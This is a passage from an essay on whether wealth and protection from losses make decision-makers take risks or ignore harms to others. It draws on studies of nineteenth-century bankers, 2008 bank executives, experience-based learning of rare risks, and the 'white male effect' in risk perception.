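Wealth can weaken the filter further. Taleb and Sandis admire a rule in Hammurabi's code, some 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. Wealth would not soften that penalty. But they accept that a payment can replace the physical penalty, and a payment that would ruin a poor builder might hardly affect a rich one. To have the same effect on both, the penalty would have to rise with wealth. Henry Ford's losses in the Amazon eventually ended his project there, but they never came close to putting him out of business.

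### Bankers who married before and after a law

Whether protection from losses makes people take more risk is hard to test, because people with a lot of protection usually differ in other ways from people with little. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) examines a case in which people's protection depended on when they married.

They studied nationally regulated banks in the six New England states between 1867 and 1880. The government did not insure deposits, and the banks were too small to expect a rescue. A bank's president earned a flat salary but usually owned a large block of the bank's shares, averaging 20% among the hundred or so presidents with surviving records. The shares carried *double liability*. A banker who had invested $10,000 in a bank that failed could lose that money and up to $10,000 more, as Waikar (2018) explains in *Should Bankers Be Forced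 to Put Some Skin in the Game?*, an article for Stanford's business school.

Under the old common law, a bride's movable property passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. Between 1844 and 1862, each of the six states passed a law that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for new marriages. In 1870, two bank presidents in the same county, under the same regulator, could stand to lose very different amounts if one had married before the law and the other after.

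The protected presidents were about ten years younger on average than the others, and 45% of them had remarried, against 11% of the others. Koudijs and colleagues compared banks in the same county and year, and checked whether the results held after adjusting for the president's age and his age at first marriage. They found no sign that future bankers had timed their weddings to get protection. Household wealth was similar, at about $102,000 for the protected presidents and $123,000 for the others. The comparison therefore comes close to separating the effect of being protected from the effect of being wealthy, which very little other evidence on this subject can do.

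Banks with protected presidents took more risk before the financial panic of 1873. The average bank held $1.34 in loans and securities for each dollar of its capital, and a protected president added about nine cents to that. These banks had as large a share of overdue loans as the others, but they wrote off fewer of them and more often let the borrower roll the debt over. They also made more loans above the legal limit for a single borrower. Such loans averaged 6% of total lending across all banks, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher under protected presidents. In the journal version of the paper, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) describe some of the extra lending as fraudulent.

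During the depression that followed, from 1873 to 1878, banks with protected presidents earned less than comparable banks, by about 4% of their capital. By the end of the depression, their deposits were about 12% lower and their lending about 8% lower. The earnings result is the least certain, because in the simplest comparison it could be due to chance. But the effects on borrowing, earnings, deposits and lending were all strongest where the president's wife came from a relatively rich family, as we would expect if the wife's money was the reason.

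Elijah Drew, a lumber merchant, founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872. A year later his second wife, whom he had married after the Massachusetts law, inherited $250,000. The bank examiner complained repeatedly about Drew's bookkeeping. A large loan that Drew had passed off as safe commercial paper turned out to depend on speculative property in Houston, and the bank collapsed in 1877. The regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew and collected none of it. Mrs Drew had promised to support the bank to save her husband's good name, but changed her mind when she learned how much it had lost.

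Drew lost his own assets in the failure, but his wife was rich and her money would still be there afterwards. To explain the effect of this protection, Koudijs and colleagues use a model with the same logarithmic utility as the coin toss. In this model, losing everything is infinitely bad, so a banker with all his household's wealth at stake would refuse any chance of total ruin, however small. If half of a $100,000 household fortune were in his wife's name, he would accept a one in twenty chance of losing the other half in return for a gain of only about $3,700 the rest of the time. Real bankers were surely less absolute about ruin than this, but protecting part of their household's wealth would still have made them more willing to take risks.

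The study measures what bankers did, and only indirectly what they believed. Some of the evidence suggests that they knew about the risks. A banker who disguises a forbidden loan as an ordinary one must know that it is forbidden. He may still expect the borrower to repay, and some borrowers did. Edwin McNeil, another protected president, lent heavily to a local railroad against the rules, and the railroad did well through the depression.

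McNeil's luck raises the possibility that protected bankers were doing something useful. Defenders of limited liability argue that exposed owners are too cautious and turn down risky projects that would benefit everyone. Koudijs and colleagues tested this by looking at which of 912 manufacturing firms had steam engines in 1870, since these were expensive and often required credit. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, but whether protected presidents controlled that capital made no detectable difference. Banks with protected presidents also did not lend more in total. They seem to have lent a similar amount, using more of the depositors' money and less of their own.

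This counts against the defence of insulation, at least for bankers, though Koudijs and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. Steam engines were one investment among many, and matching firms with their lenders by county is crude. The result also concerns protection for the people who ran the banks, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary investors would buy shares in a railway or a drug company if they could lose their houses when it failed.

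### What bankers stood to lose in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis led to a dispute over whether bankers had known what they were doing. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) use the term "managerial incentives hypothesis" for the view that pay schemes led executives to take excessive risks, which benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found little support for the idea that bank chiefs are more careful when their own money is at stake. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive of the 95 large American banks they examined held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and a typical holding was about eight times a year's pay. The banks whose chiefs had the most at stake did no better in the crisis than the others, and on some measures did worse. When the researchers measured a chief's stake by how many dollars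 he would gain from a 1% rise in the share price, a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. When they measured it by the fraction of the bank that he owned, they found no clear relationship with returns. Cash bonuses and stock options did not predict worse results either, once they allowed for other differences between the banks.

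More than three-quarters of the chiefs reported no sales of the shares they held at the end of 2006, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no hedging transactions of the kinds they searched for. The average chief lost about $31 million on his shares, and the median chief about $5 million. Anyone who knew that a collapse was coming would have sold, so this is good evidence that the chiefs misjudged the danger.

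It is much weaker evidence against moral hazard. The owner who had borrowed $900,000 preferred the risky project because it left the shares worth $250,000 on average instead of $150,000. A manager would have the same preference whether he held 1% of those shares or 50%. More shares give him more to lose, but also more to gain from a gamble whose worst losses fall on the lenders. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested whether the chief executives' interests matched those of shareholders, and shareholders in a heavily indebted bank can profit from risks that are bad for everyone else.

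Koudijs and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the results for 2008 differ from those for earlier crises. They cite Carlson and Calomiris, who found that in the crisis of 1893 banks were less likely to fail if their managers owned more of the shares. Banks had less debt then than in 2008, and their shareholders had double liability. In 2008 a chief executive with a large shareholding had more to lose than one without, but neither bore the losses that fell on creditors or taxpayers.

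The chiefs' losses also look smaller over a longer period. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had taken out since 2000.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | about $327 million | about $164 million |
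| Net proceeds from shares and options | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Value of holdings at the start | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Net gain, excluding salaries | over $650 million | over $400 million |

Neither bank took back any of the bonuses, although the record profits that had justified them largely vanished. Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman, lost $931 million on paper, measured from the peak share price, but he had received about $523 million from bonuses and share sales since 2000. Ignoring taxes, spending and his other assets, his fortune fell by nearly two-thirds, from about $1.45 billion to a little over half a billion, which still left him with an enormous buffer.

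These totals show that the executives did not lose everything, but they still had something to lose. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that both teams would have made far more if their firms had survived, and that the shares they kept show they did not expect a collapse. Their better argument is that both teams sold shares in every year of the period, so each year's price mattered to them, and that they kept bonuses based on profits that later disappeared. This resembles the pay of Taleb and Sandis's manager, except that the executives also had a great deal of their own money in their firms. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, but say they have not shown that it affected any decision.

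Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at the homes people in the industry bought for themselves to find out what they believed about the housing market. They sampled mid-level managers from the attendance list of a large 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of packaging mortgages into securities for investors. These managers traded or issued the securities, and should have been among the first to notice trouble. Whatever their bonuses encouraged them to do at work, they had every reason to be careful with their own homes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing: stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders, and lawyers who did not specialise in property.

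Managers who saw the crash coming could have sold their houses between 2004 and 2006. Since moving is expensive and crashes are hard to time, Cheng and colleagues also looked for milder caution, such as not buying a second home. They found no sign of either. The managers were more likely than the comparison groups to buy a second home or move to a more expensive house, especially in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger than in New York. They had exposed their own households to the danger, and their housing investments then did worse than those of the comparison groups.

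Cheng and colleagues offer evidence that mistaken beliefs contributed to the housing crisis, but they do not claim that moral hazard played no part. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2014) went further than they did when it headed its post on the study *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs, not moral hazard*. They say that beliefs and incentives could each have made the other worse, because a lender with little reason to check a borrower's income has even less if he thinks house prices will never fall. They also caution that the managers' own homes reveal little about their views on subprime mortgages, which went to much riskier borrowers. Emails that came out in later lawsuits show people in the business deriding the securities they sold as garbage. Someone could think that of the loans and still consider a beach house a good investment, which would make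 him guilty of both indifference and misjudgement.

Moral hazard explains the New England case better than misjudgement does, because similar bank presidents in the same places took different risks depending on how much of their household's money creditors could reach. Misjudgement alone would not explain why their risk-taking varied with when they married, unless the protected presidents also stopped looking closely at their loans. But moral hazard cannot explain why Wall Street managers bought expensive houses just before a crash, since they were risking their own money. They made this mistake even though their work gave them better information than most buyers had.

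## What people who are spared failure do not learn

The Wall Street managers who bought second homes shortly before the crash had spent most of their careers watching house prices rise. People who judge a danger by their own experience often underestimate rare disasters, because they usually haven't lived through one.

Suppose a landlord skips the yearly boiler inspections in his flats, and each skipped inspection carries a 1% chance that carbon monoxide makes a tenant ill. After 50 skipped inspections, there is about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that no tenant has fallen ill. If many such landlords estimated the risk from their own records, about 60% would put it at zero. About 31% would have seen one illness and would put it at 2%, and the other 9% would put it at 4% or more. Their estimates would average the correct 1%, but most would be too low.

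This helps to explain why missing information would make people underestimate the risk, as the argument about the rich requires, but the explanation applies to poor landlords as much as to rich ones. The underestimate also takes a long time to correct, because at a true risk of 1%, a landlord would have to skip about 300 inspections to have a 95% chance of seeing even one illness.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how people choose when they must learn the odds for themselves. They offered 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles, with small real payoffs. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each press drew a result from one of the gambles. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

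In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% (18 of 25) of those who had pressed the buttons. Twelve of those 25 had seen the 32-point loss less than 10% of the time. All twelve gambled, while six of the other 13 did.

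The students stopped pressing early, typically after about seven draws from each button, and seven draws leave a 48% chance of never seeing a result that comes up one time in ten. Across all six problems, 78% of them saw the rare result less often than its odds implied. They also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted the final choice 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the first half. Rare events are seldom among the most recent draws, so this habit would make people neglect them even after many draws.

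*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, by Barron and Ursino (2013), examines an objection from Fox and Hadar, who think the students may have weighed what they saw sensibly but seen an unrepresentative sample. If so, the landlord with a clean record lacks information about the risk. If Hertwig and colleagues are right that people give too much weight to recent draws, he might have that information and still underweight it, which would leave his tenants in the same danger.

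None of these students was insulated, since each was paid according to the gamble they chose. Hertwig and colleagues' everyday example also involves people with good reason to pay attention. About one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look this up may worry, but few doctors have ever seen a case, so doctors may give the risk less weight than the figure warrants. People learn much more from exposure about common harms than about rare ones. Insulation makes a difference once a harm occurs, such as when a tenant falls ill and the landlord either gets the bill or never hears about it.

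### Feedback that misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a setting "kind" if it gives people accurate feedback on their judgements, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. His example of a kind setting is weather forecasting, an example repeated by the Learning Spy (2015) in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* A forecaster who predicts rain for Tuesday knows by Tuesday night whether she was right. In *Kind and Wicked*, Walton (2024) lists delayed feedback as another feature of wicked settings, and considers such settings common in complex systems that involve people. The landlord's setting is wicked because he sees the saved inspection fees the same month, but the illness may come six years later and look like flu.

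Hogarth's most striking case is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before his patients had symptoms. He went from bed to bed feeling their tongues with his bare hands, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them. He got plenty of feedback, but all of it seemed to confirm his skill, and the illnesses that harmed his patients improved his reputation. He need not have been rich or callous for this to happen.

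In later work, Hogarth and his co-authors asked how closely the setting in which people learn matches the one in which they use what they have learned. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, recommends the idea to engineers, and it also applies to industrialists. Henry Ford could find out from a few months' sales whether a change to his cars had been a mistake. A rubber tree takes about six years to be ready for tapping, so an error in planting might not show in the harvest until long after the planter had repeated it across thousands of acres. Ford had learned to trust his judgement in the car business, where he saw results quickly, and then relied on it to grow rubber without that feedback.

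Wealth can also improve feedback. A rich landlord can put an alarm in every flat and have the readings sent to his phone, which a poor landlord might struggle to afford. But the feedback most likely to be missing is about other people's losses, and even when people hear of those losses, they seem to learn less from them than from their own.

*Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (2019) compares investors who lost their own money when banks failed after the 2007–2009 financial crisis with people whose relatives lost money and people who only lived where a bank had failed. It measures caution by whether people sell shares they inherit, because selling takes a deliberate decision, whereas people who have never bought shares may just not have got round to it. It was the investors' own losses that made them shy away from risk. If people learn less from a brother's losses than from their own, they will probably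 learn very little from the illness of a stranger in a flat they have never visited.

### What employees leave out

A rich landlord may leave all dealings with his tenants to a letting agent, who wants to keep the contract. Suppose each skipped inspection has a 1% chance of causing an illness, and the agent reports one illness in five and blames the rest on flu. After 200 skipped inspections, a landlord who heard about every illness would have a 13% chance of having heard of none. With this agent, the chance is 67%.

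If the decision-maker knew that his agent left out four in five cases, he could multiply the reported number by five. But he cannot learn that fraction from the reports alone, because an agent who is keeping quiet sends in the same blank page as one with nothing to report.

This can go wrong even if the agent is honest. Suppose the landlord believes his boilers are safe, and judges agents partly by whether they seem to know what they are talking about. An agent who warns him about the boilers will seem a poor judge of them, and one who thinks they are fine will seem sensible. If he keeps the second agent and lets the first go, his reports will come from someone who sincerely agrees with him.

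Power over other people's jobs is enough to discourage them from criticising frankly. A café manager on a modest salary probably hears few frank opinions of her rota, but she cannot replace everyone who disagrees with her because she needs staff to run the café. Someone very rich can replace a critic with little trouble, and is also surrounded by people outside their staff who hope for a donation, an investment or an invitation. So wealth probably makes the problem worse, although a lottery winner who has no staff, and whose relatives speak frankly, may be better informed than the café manager.

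Employees sometimes speak up, as Archibald Johnston did about the thatched houses at Fordlandia. Some rich people pay for candour, like the man in Carmichael's interviews who hired a gatekeeper. But he was buying protection for his own money, and he would eventually have noticed if it had failed. A rich man who hired someone to tell him about the harm he did to strangers would find it much harder to know whether that person was doing the job.

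### Chief executives who grew up near disasters

If people learn caution from bad experiences, those who have had them should take fewer risks than those who have not. *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau, 2017) tested this on the heads of American companies and found a more complicated relationship between bad experiences and risk-taking.

The researchers had no record of what the executives had lived through, so they inferred it from each executive's birthplace. For 1,508 American-born chief executives, they looked up the deaths from earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, fires and other natural disasters in the executive's birth county when he or she was between 5 and 15, and divided the deaths by the county's population. They classed the tenth of executives whose counties had the highest death rates as having "extreme" exposure, and the rest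 whose counties had any disaster deaths as "medium". About a third of the executives came from counties with no such deaths and served as the baseline.

| Compared with chief executives from counties with no disaster deaths | Medium exposure | Extreme exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Company debt relative to assets (average 25%) | 3.3 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Cash relative to assets | 1.2 points lower | 2.2 points higher |
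| Chance of announcing a takeover in a given year (average 30%) | 6.1 points higher | 8.1 points lower |
| Yearly volatility of the share price (average 35%) | 3.7 points higher | 3.6 points lower |
| Buyer's share return when it announces a takeover | 0.57 points lower | 1.25 points higher |

On all these measures, executives who had grown up near mild disasters ran bolder companies than the baseline group, and those who had grown up near severe ones ran more cautious companies. The yearly chance of bankruptcy differed by about two percentage points between the mild and severe groups, compared with an average chance of 1%. Adra, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Life Disaster Exposure and the Investment Response to Monetary Policy*, found that executives who had grown up near mild disasters also increased their companies' investment more aggressively when monetary policy unexpectedly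 loosened.

Bernile and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They controlled for the company, the year, the executive's birth year and home state, and the birth county's usual death rate from disasters, so they were roughly comparing people from equally dangerous places, some of whom happened to experience fewer disasters as children. They also reassigned the executives to random birth counties 500 times, and the pattern disappeared.

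The weak point in the study by Bernile and colleagues is the assumption that the executives stayed where they were born. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) opens with Steve Jobs, under whom Apple carried no long-term debt for most of his tenure, and his successor Tim Cook, who borrowed. More people had died in disasters in San Francisco, Jobs's birthplace, during his formative years than in Cook's birthplace of Mobile, Alabama. But Jobs grew up mostly in Mountain View and Cook in Robertsdale, both outside the counties where they were born. As a check, the researchers repeated their tests on executives who had received their social security number, usually as teenagers, in the state of their birth, and the results got stronger. Jobs and Cook would probably both have been included in that group, though, since each had moved within his state.

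The medium group is also very broad. In a county of two million people, a single storm death in ten years could put every future chief executive of the right age into it, and most of those children would never have heard about the death. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they do not account for the result, but they do make the large measured differences surprising. And company boards choose their chief executives, so a board that wanted to take more risks may have looked for someone bold.

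The behaviour of executives whose counties had no disaster deaths "falls right in the middle of the risk spectrum", according to Lundquist College's *Building the Risk-Loving CEO*. If people became reckless because they had never experienced danger, this group should have been the boldest. Instead, the boldest executives had probably seen disasters do only limited damage, which Bernile and colleagues think desensitised them to the consequences of risk.

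Wealth could have a similar effect by turning severe failures into mild ones. A man who bankrupts a company but keeps his houses may conclude that bankruptcy is not so bad. This is a guess by analogy, because Bernile and colleagues did not measure how rich the executives' families were. Business failures also differ from the disasters in the study. Children do not cause hurricanes, so living through one gives them no feedback on their decisions, and family money cannot undo the deaths. The study also measured what executives did with their companies, which could reflect how much risk they were willing to take as easily as how well they judged it. Share prices reacted poorly to the medium group's takeovers, which hints that the executives' judgement was at fault, since investors evidently thought less of those deals.

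### Who knows where the shoe pinches

Even a landlord who receives every figure he asks for may know less about his building than the people who live in it. The American philosopher John Dewey made this point about government in lectures in 1926. Walter Lippmann had recently argued that ordinary citizens knew too little about public affairs to direct policy, and others proposed leaving policy to experts. Dewey replied that the wearer of a shoe "knows best that it pinches" and can point to the sore spot, though a shoemaker may be better at deciding how to mend it. He thought that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, which weakens their knowledge of social matters.

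The comparison with a pinching shoe works well for some harms and badly for others. A tenant knows better than anyone that the bedroom is damp and which wall the mould grows on. But carbon monoxide has no smell, and a tenant whose boiler is leaking it may think she just has a headache. People need an expert to identify harms they cannot feel or cannot connect with their cause, as well as to fix them.

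Anderson (2007), in *Fair Opportunity in Education*, develops the thought into an argument about who should hold positions of responsibility. By an elite, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson means something much wider than billionaires, including managers, professionals and politicians. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Elites owe their positions to the good they are supposed to do for everyone, including people who have much less than they do.
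2. To do that good, they need to know what problems other people have, in addition to having the technical skill to solve them.
3. People acquire some of this knowledge only by living with a problem, or by dealing on equal terms with those who do.
4. Where rich and poor live apart and go to different schools, the children of the well-off grow up without it and tend to rely on stereotypes instead.
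5. An elite made up of those children will therefore serve other people badly, however able and well-meaning its members are.
6. A society should therefore draw its elites from every social group, and educate their future members together.

This argument is about misjudgement rather than indifference. The fourth step is more about social separation than money, so it applies to a professor on an ordinary salary who lives in a suburb full of other professors, but not to a rich family that sends its children to a mixed local school.

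Even within a single village, people without great wealth can cut themselves off from what others know. In an interview, Anderson and White (2019) discuss the idea, which Anderson takes from Dewey, that democracy is a way for people to inquire together into their common problems. Anderson's paper on the epistemology of democracy describes a case where such an inquiry went wrong. Community forestry groups in South Asia suppressed the participation of women, who gather much of the firewood and fodder and so know a great deal about the forest. The men therefore missed what their wives and neighbours could have told them.

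The sixth step is less certain than the others. A girl who leaves a poor district at eighteen and becomes a minister at fifty knows the district as it was thirty-two years ago. She may still know whom to ring, and may be quicker to suspect that a reassuring report is wrong. Contact as adults does not guarantee understanding either. John Rogge lived on Ford's plantation and still misjudged the workers there. Anderson could answer that he dealt with them as their boss and not on equal terms. That is a fair answer, but it means very few employers will ever meet her standard.

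### Not needing to know

In Anderson's account, elites have had too little opportunity to learn about other people's problems. The philosopher José Medina is more interested in why privileged people don't use the opportunities they have. His book *The Epistemology of Resistance* (2013), which is mainly about race and gender, traces their ignorance and insensitivity to social arrogance, according to a review by Ann Ferguson.

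Medina describes some of this ignorance as *not needing to know*. A housekeeper has to learn her employer's moods, habits and timetable to keep her job. Her employer can see her in the kitchen most days for twenty years and never ask how she gets home at night, because he doesn't need to know.

In other cases, Medina thinks, privileged people *need not to know*, because knowing would make them lose something or think less of themselves. The factory owner who turned down a cheap water test is an example, if he already suspected enough to fear the result.

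Medina also describes *meta-blindness*, his term for blindness to one's own blindness. An employer who knows he is ignorant about night buses can ask about them, but one who has never thought about how his housekeeper gets home won't think to ask, and may sincerely describe himself as well informed about her life. The landlord with a clean record, by contrast, has asked himself how dangerous the boilers are and got the wrong answer.

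Philosophers often group Medina with standpoint theorists, who hold that disadvantaged people can be better placed to understand certain facts about society. *Redrawing the Map*, a paper on Medina's account, argues that his account is related to theirs but distinct. Medina describes intellectual vices and virtues, which are habits, so a rich person can have the vices even if nobody else knows better, and can also get rid of them. But Medina offers an interpretation of how privileged people think. Many people with little money also know little about how their neighbours live, and he does not measure how common these habits are among the rich, or whether they are more common among them than among other people.

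### A reason to ask

An obvious reply to Dewey, Anderson and Medina is that people can learn about a problem without having it. A donor who has never had malaria can find out from surveys how many children it kills in a district, a number that no individual mother there is likely to know. Rich people can also pay for research, subscribe to good newspapers and employ advisers who grew up poor.

The button experiment supports this reply. On four of the six problems, including the one with the rare large loss, the students who read the odds chose the better gamble more often than those who learned by experience. People often learn more about rare harms from a sound statistic than from a lifetime of personal experience. Anderson's third step therefore cannot be true of all the knowledge elites need, although it may be true of some, such as how it feels to ask an official for money.

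But somebody has to decide to collect the statistic. The landlord's agent sends him a monthly report with columns for rent, empty flats and repairs, and none for illness. Adding one would cost almost nothing, and the landlord would probably have done it years ago if he had to pay his tenants' medical bills.

We can calculate in dollars how much reason the landlord has to ask an engineer about his boilers. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that they are a dangerous model, and an engineer could tell him for certain. If they are dangerous, his tenants will suffer $50,000 worth of harm unless he spends $10,000 on new parts. Let *w* again be the weight he gives to other people's losses.

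If *w* is 1 and he does not have the engineer's answer, he faces an average cost of $10,000 whether he buys the parts or leaves his tenants with a 20% chance of losing $50,000. With the answer, he buys the parts only if the boilers are dangerous, at an average cost of $2,000, so the answer is worth $8,000 to him. As *w* falls, the value of the answer falls too, and is equal to $10,000 × *w* − $2,000. It is worth $3,000 when *w* is 0.5, and nothing when *w* is 0.2 or less, because he would then have no reason to buy the parts even if he knew that the boilers were dangerous.

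A landlord who cares little about his tenants has no reason to find out whether their boilers are fine, so he can go on sincerely believing that they probably are. Anyone who questioned him would find him ignorant, but he is ignorant because he is indifferent. The two explanations, ignorance and indifference, are therefore harder to separate than the river case suggested, because people's estimates of a harm depend partly on how much they wanted to know about it.

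By this calculation, the landlord loses his reason to ask the engineer when the cost falls on somebody else and he doesn't much mind. Having enough money to absorb the loss does not remove that reason by itself. If the law made him pay the whole $50,000, the engineer's answer would be worth about $8,000 to him even if he cared nothing for his tenants, and about the same whether he had $10 million or $100 million. A great fortune may still make him less likely to ask, because a man who values his time at $5,000 an hour might not spend two hours on an $8,000 question.

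Concern for his tenants would be enough to make a landlord ask about the boilers, and so would curiosity. Thomas Sowell checked an old claim of his about test scores even though he had nothing to gain by it. Where a decision-maker has neither motive, other people can supply one. Dewey valued elections partly because a politician who needs votes has to consult the voters and so finds out what is troubling them. A landlord does not stand for election, so his tenants may have to rely on a safety inspector, a court or a local reporter to make him ask.

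## Do advantaged people see less danger?

If comfortable people have little reason to find out about dangers to others, they should rate those dangers lower than everyone else does. Surveys test this more directly than the behaviour of bankers or chief executives, because researchers can ask people how dangerous they think something is. The best-known survey result comes from the United States, where white men stood out, though most of them were not rich.

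Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, interviewed a random sample of 1,512 Americans by telephone in the winter of 1992–93. Each person rated the health risk to the American public from 25 hazards, including cigarettes, street drugs, nuclear waste, suntanning and computer screens, on a scale from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). White men's ratings averaged about 2.8, compared with 3.1 for white women and nonwhite men, and 3.3 for nonwhite women. White men gave lower ratings than white women on all 25 hazards, while nonwhite men and women differed reliably only on stress. An inborn difference between the sexes should appear among nonwhite people too, so the researchers looked for a social explanation of what became known as the *white male effect*.

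They first looked for the white men responsible for the gap. Starting with the lowest scorer of the 616, they set men aside one at a time until the average for the rest matched everyone else's. This took 246 men, or 40% of the white men, though later papers usually put the group at about 30%.

The procedure would have produced a "low-risk" group even if every white man had rated the hazards just a little lower than a similar woman did, because setting aside the lowest scorers eventually closes the gap for any group with a low average. Another 124 people, 101 of them white women, scored in the same low range as the men in this group.

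| | The 246 low-rating white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Have a college or postgraduate degree | 43% | 26% |
| Have a household income above $50,000 | 32% | 21% |
| Call themselves conservative | 48% | 33% |
| Trust the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 63% | 40% |
| Think society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent | 32% | 21% |
| Disagree that local residents should be able to close a nuclear plant they think is badly run | 50% | 25% |

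The group was better off than everyone else, but only a third had a household income above $50,000, which was comfortable but not wealthy in 1992. The income gap may exist only because the group was all white men, while the others included women and nonwhite men, many of whom earned less. When Flynn and colleagues adjusted for income, education, politics and several other differences, the link between being a white man and giving low ratings barely weakened, from 0.33 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no link.

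The last two rows of the table concern who may decide for whom. A man who thinks it acceptable to impose small risks on strangers may still have judged those risks accurately. Even in this group, only about a third thought imposing them was acceptable.

*Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) analysed a second national survey and confirmed that white men stood apart in their judgements of risk and in their attitudes. But the pattern was "more complex than originally thought". Asian men rated some risks much as white men did. White men also had only qualified trust in the institutions that manage risk, and preferred to control risks themselves. *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) used the same data and again separated out a low-rating group, which included 48% of white men, too many to be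 a handful of outliers.

### Three explanations

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked on all of these studies, suggested with his colleagues that white men may find the world safer because they run and benefit from many of the activities that cause the risks. Another possibility is that the men's low ratings are accurate because they are in less danger. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, that people dismiss dangers when taking them seriously would threaten their group's standing.

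Comparing two people who break the usual pattern helps separate these explanations. One is a Black woman who owns a chemical company and lives far from its plant. The other is a white man who drives a truck for her, rents a flat beside the plant and could not last a month without his wages. An interviewer asks both how much risk chemical pollution poses to the American public.

If Slovic is right, the owner should give a low rating, since she controls the plant and profits from it, and the driver should give a high one. Satterfield and colleagues found some support for this. They used six questions to measure how vulnerable people felt, including whether they often felt discriminated against and whether they were benefiting from economic growth. They also asked whether minority communities bore more than their share of pollution. White men who scored high on both measures rated the hazards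 much as everyone else did.

However, there were only 34 of these men, and feeling vulnerable is close to seeing danger. One of the six statements was "I have very little control over risks to my health", and anyone who agrees with that will probably rate health risks as high. Household income made no difference of its own in this survey, although people with more education gave lower ratings. The income result might be misleading, because the researchers had adjusted for how vulnerable people felt. If money makes people see less danger by making them feel safe, that adjustment would have hidden the effect.

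Evidence is mixed on whether people who work with a technology fear it less. *Privilege and 9/11* (Torres, 2006) cites research in industrial regions of Poland, where people in technical jobs worried less than other residents about the same risks. But in an American study that Flynn and colleagues mention, female physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than male physical scientists did, although they presumably understood it just as well.

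The second explanation is that low ratings reflect less exposure. If so, the owner should again give a low rating and the driver a high one. Exposure did differ between groups. In the 1992–93 survey, 45% of white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65% of nonwhite respondents. But exposure cannot fully explain the gap. Torres cites a study of Philadelphia residents in which nonwhite people were more concerned than white people with similar exposure.

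The wording of the question is another problem for this explanation. The interviewers asked about the risk to the American public, and the right answer to that is the same whoever gives it. If the owner says "slight" because the air is clean on her own street, she is judging the whole country by her street. Her exposure would explain her answer but not make it accurate, and she would be underestimating the danger to others, as the argument about the rich predicts.

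The pattern of ratings also makes it unlikely that white men were simply better informed. They were less likely than other people to call computer screens a high risk, and they were right. But they were also less likely to call smoking a high risk (56% of them did), at a time when it was killing roughly 400,000 Americans a year. Better-informed people would have rated some hazards lower than everyone else did, but smoking higher.

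### Dangers that threaten a way of life

Kahan's explanation is based on people's values, so its predictions are different. It predicts that the owner will take pollution seriously, despite her money, if she believes strongly in equality. It also predicts that the driver will dismiss the danger, even though he lives next to it, if he believes in self-reliance and respect for authority.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), using a telephone survey of 1,844 Americans. They scored people on one scale from *egalitarian* to *hierarchical*, based on how far they accepted differences in rank and traditional roles, and another from *solidarist* to *individualist*, based on how far they thought people should fend for themselves. They then asked about nuclear power, global warming and pollution.

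White men who were hierarchical and individualist averaged 2.61 on the concern scale, while egalitarian, solidarist white men averaged 3.23, close to the average for Black men and women. After accounting for the low ratings of hierarchical white men, the researchers found no remaining difference by sex or race. They had selected this group by its values rather than its risk ratings, so the result did not follow automatically from the method, as it partly did for Flynn and colleagues. Household income made no detectable difference.

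The questions about abortion are the best evidence that people's perceptions of risk depend on more than a general sense of security. Hierarchical white men, who were the least worried about the environment, were more inclined than egalitarian white men to think that abortion endangers a woman's health. Among white people, hierarchical women were the most inclined to think so. Kahan and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that abortion rights seem to devalue motherhood, from which these women get much of their standing. If wealth or power simply made people fearless, hierarchical white men should have played down this risk too.

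The 2007 version of the paper, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, named this tendency *identity-protective cognition*. Kahan later wrote for the Cultural Cognition Project that hierarchical, individualist white men make up less than a sixth of the population. He predicted that they would worry more than other people about regulations that threaten their roles, and reported that new survey data fitted the prediction.

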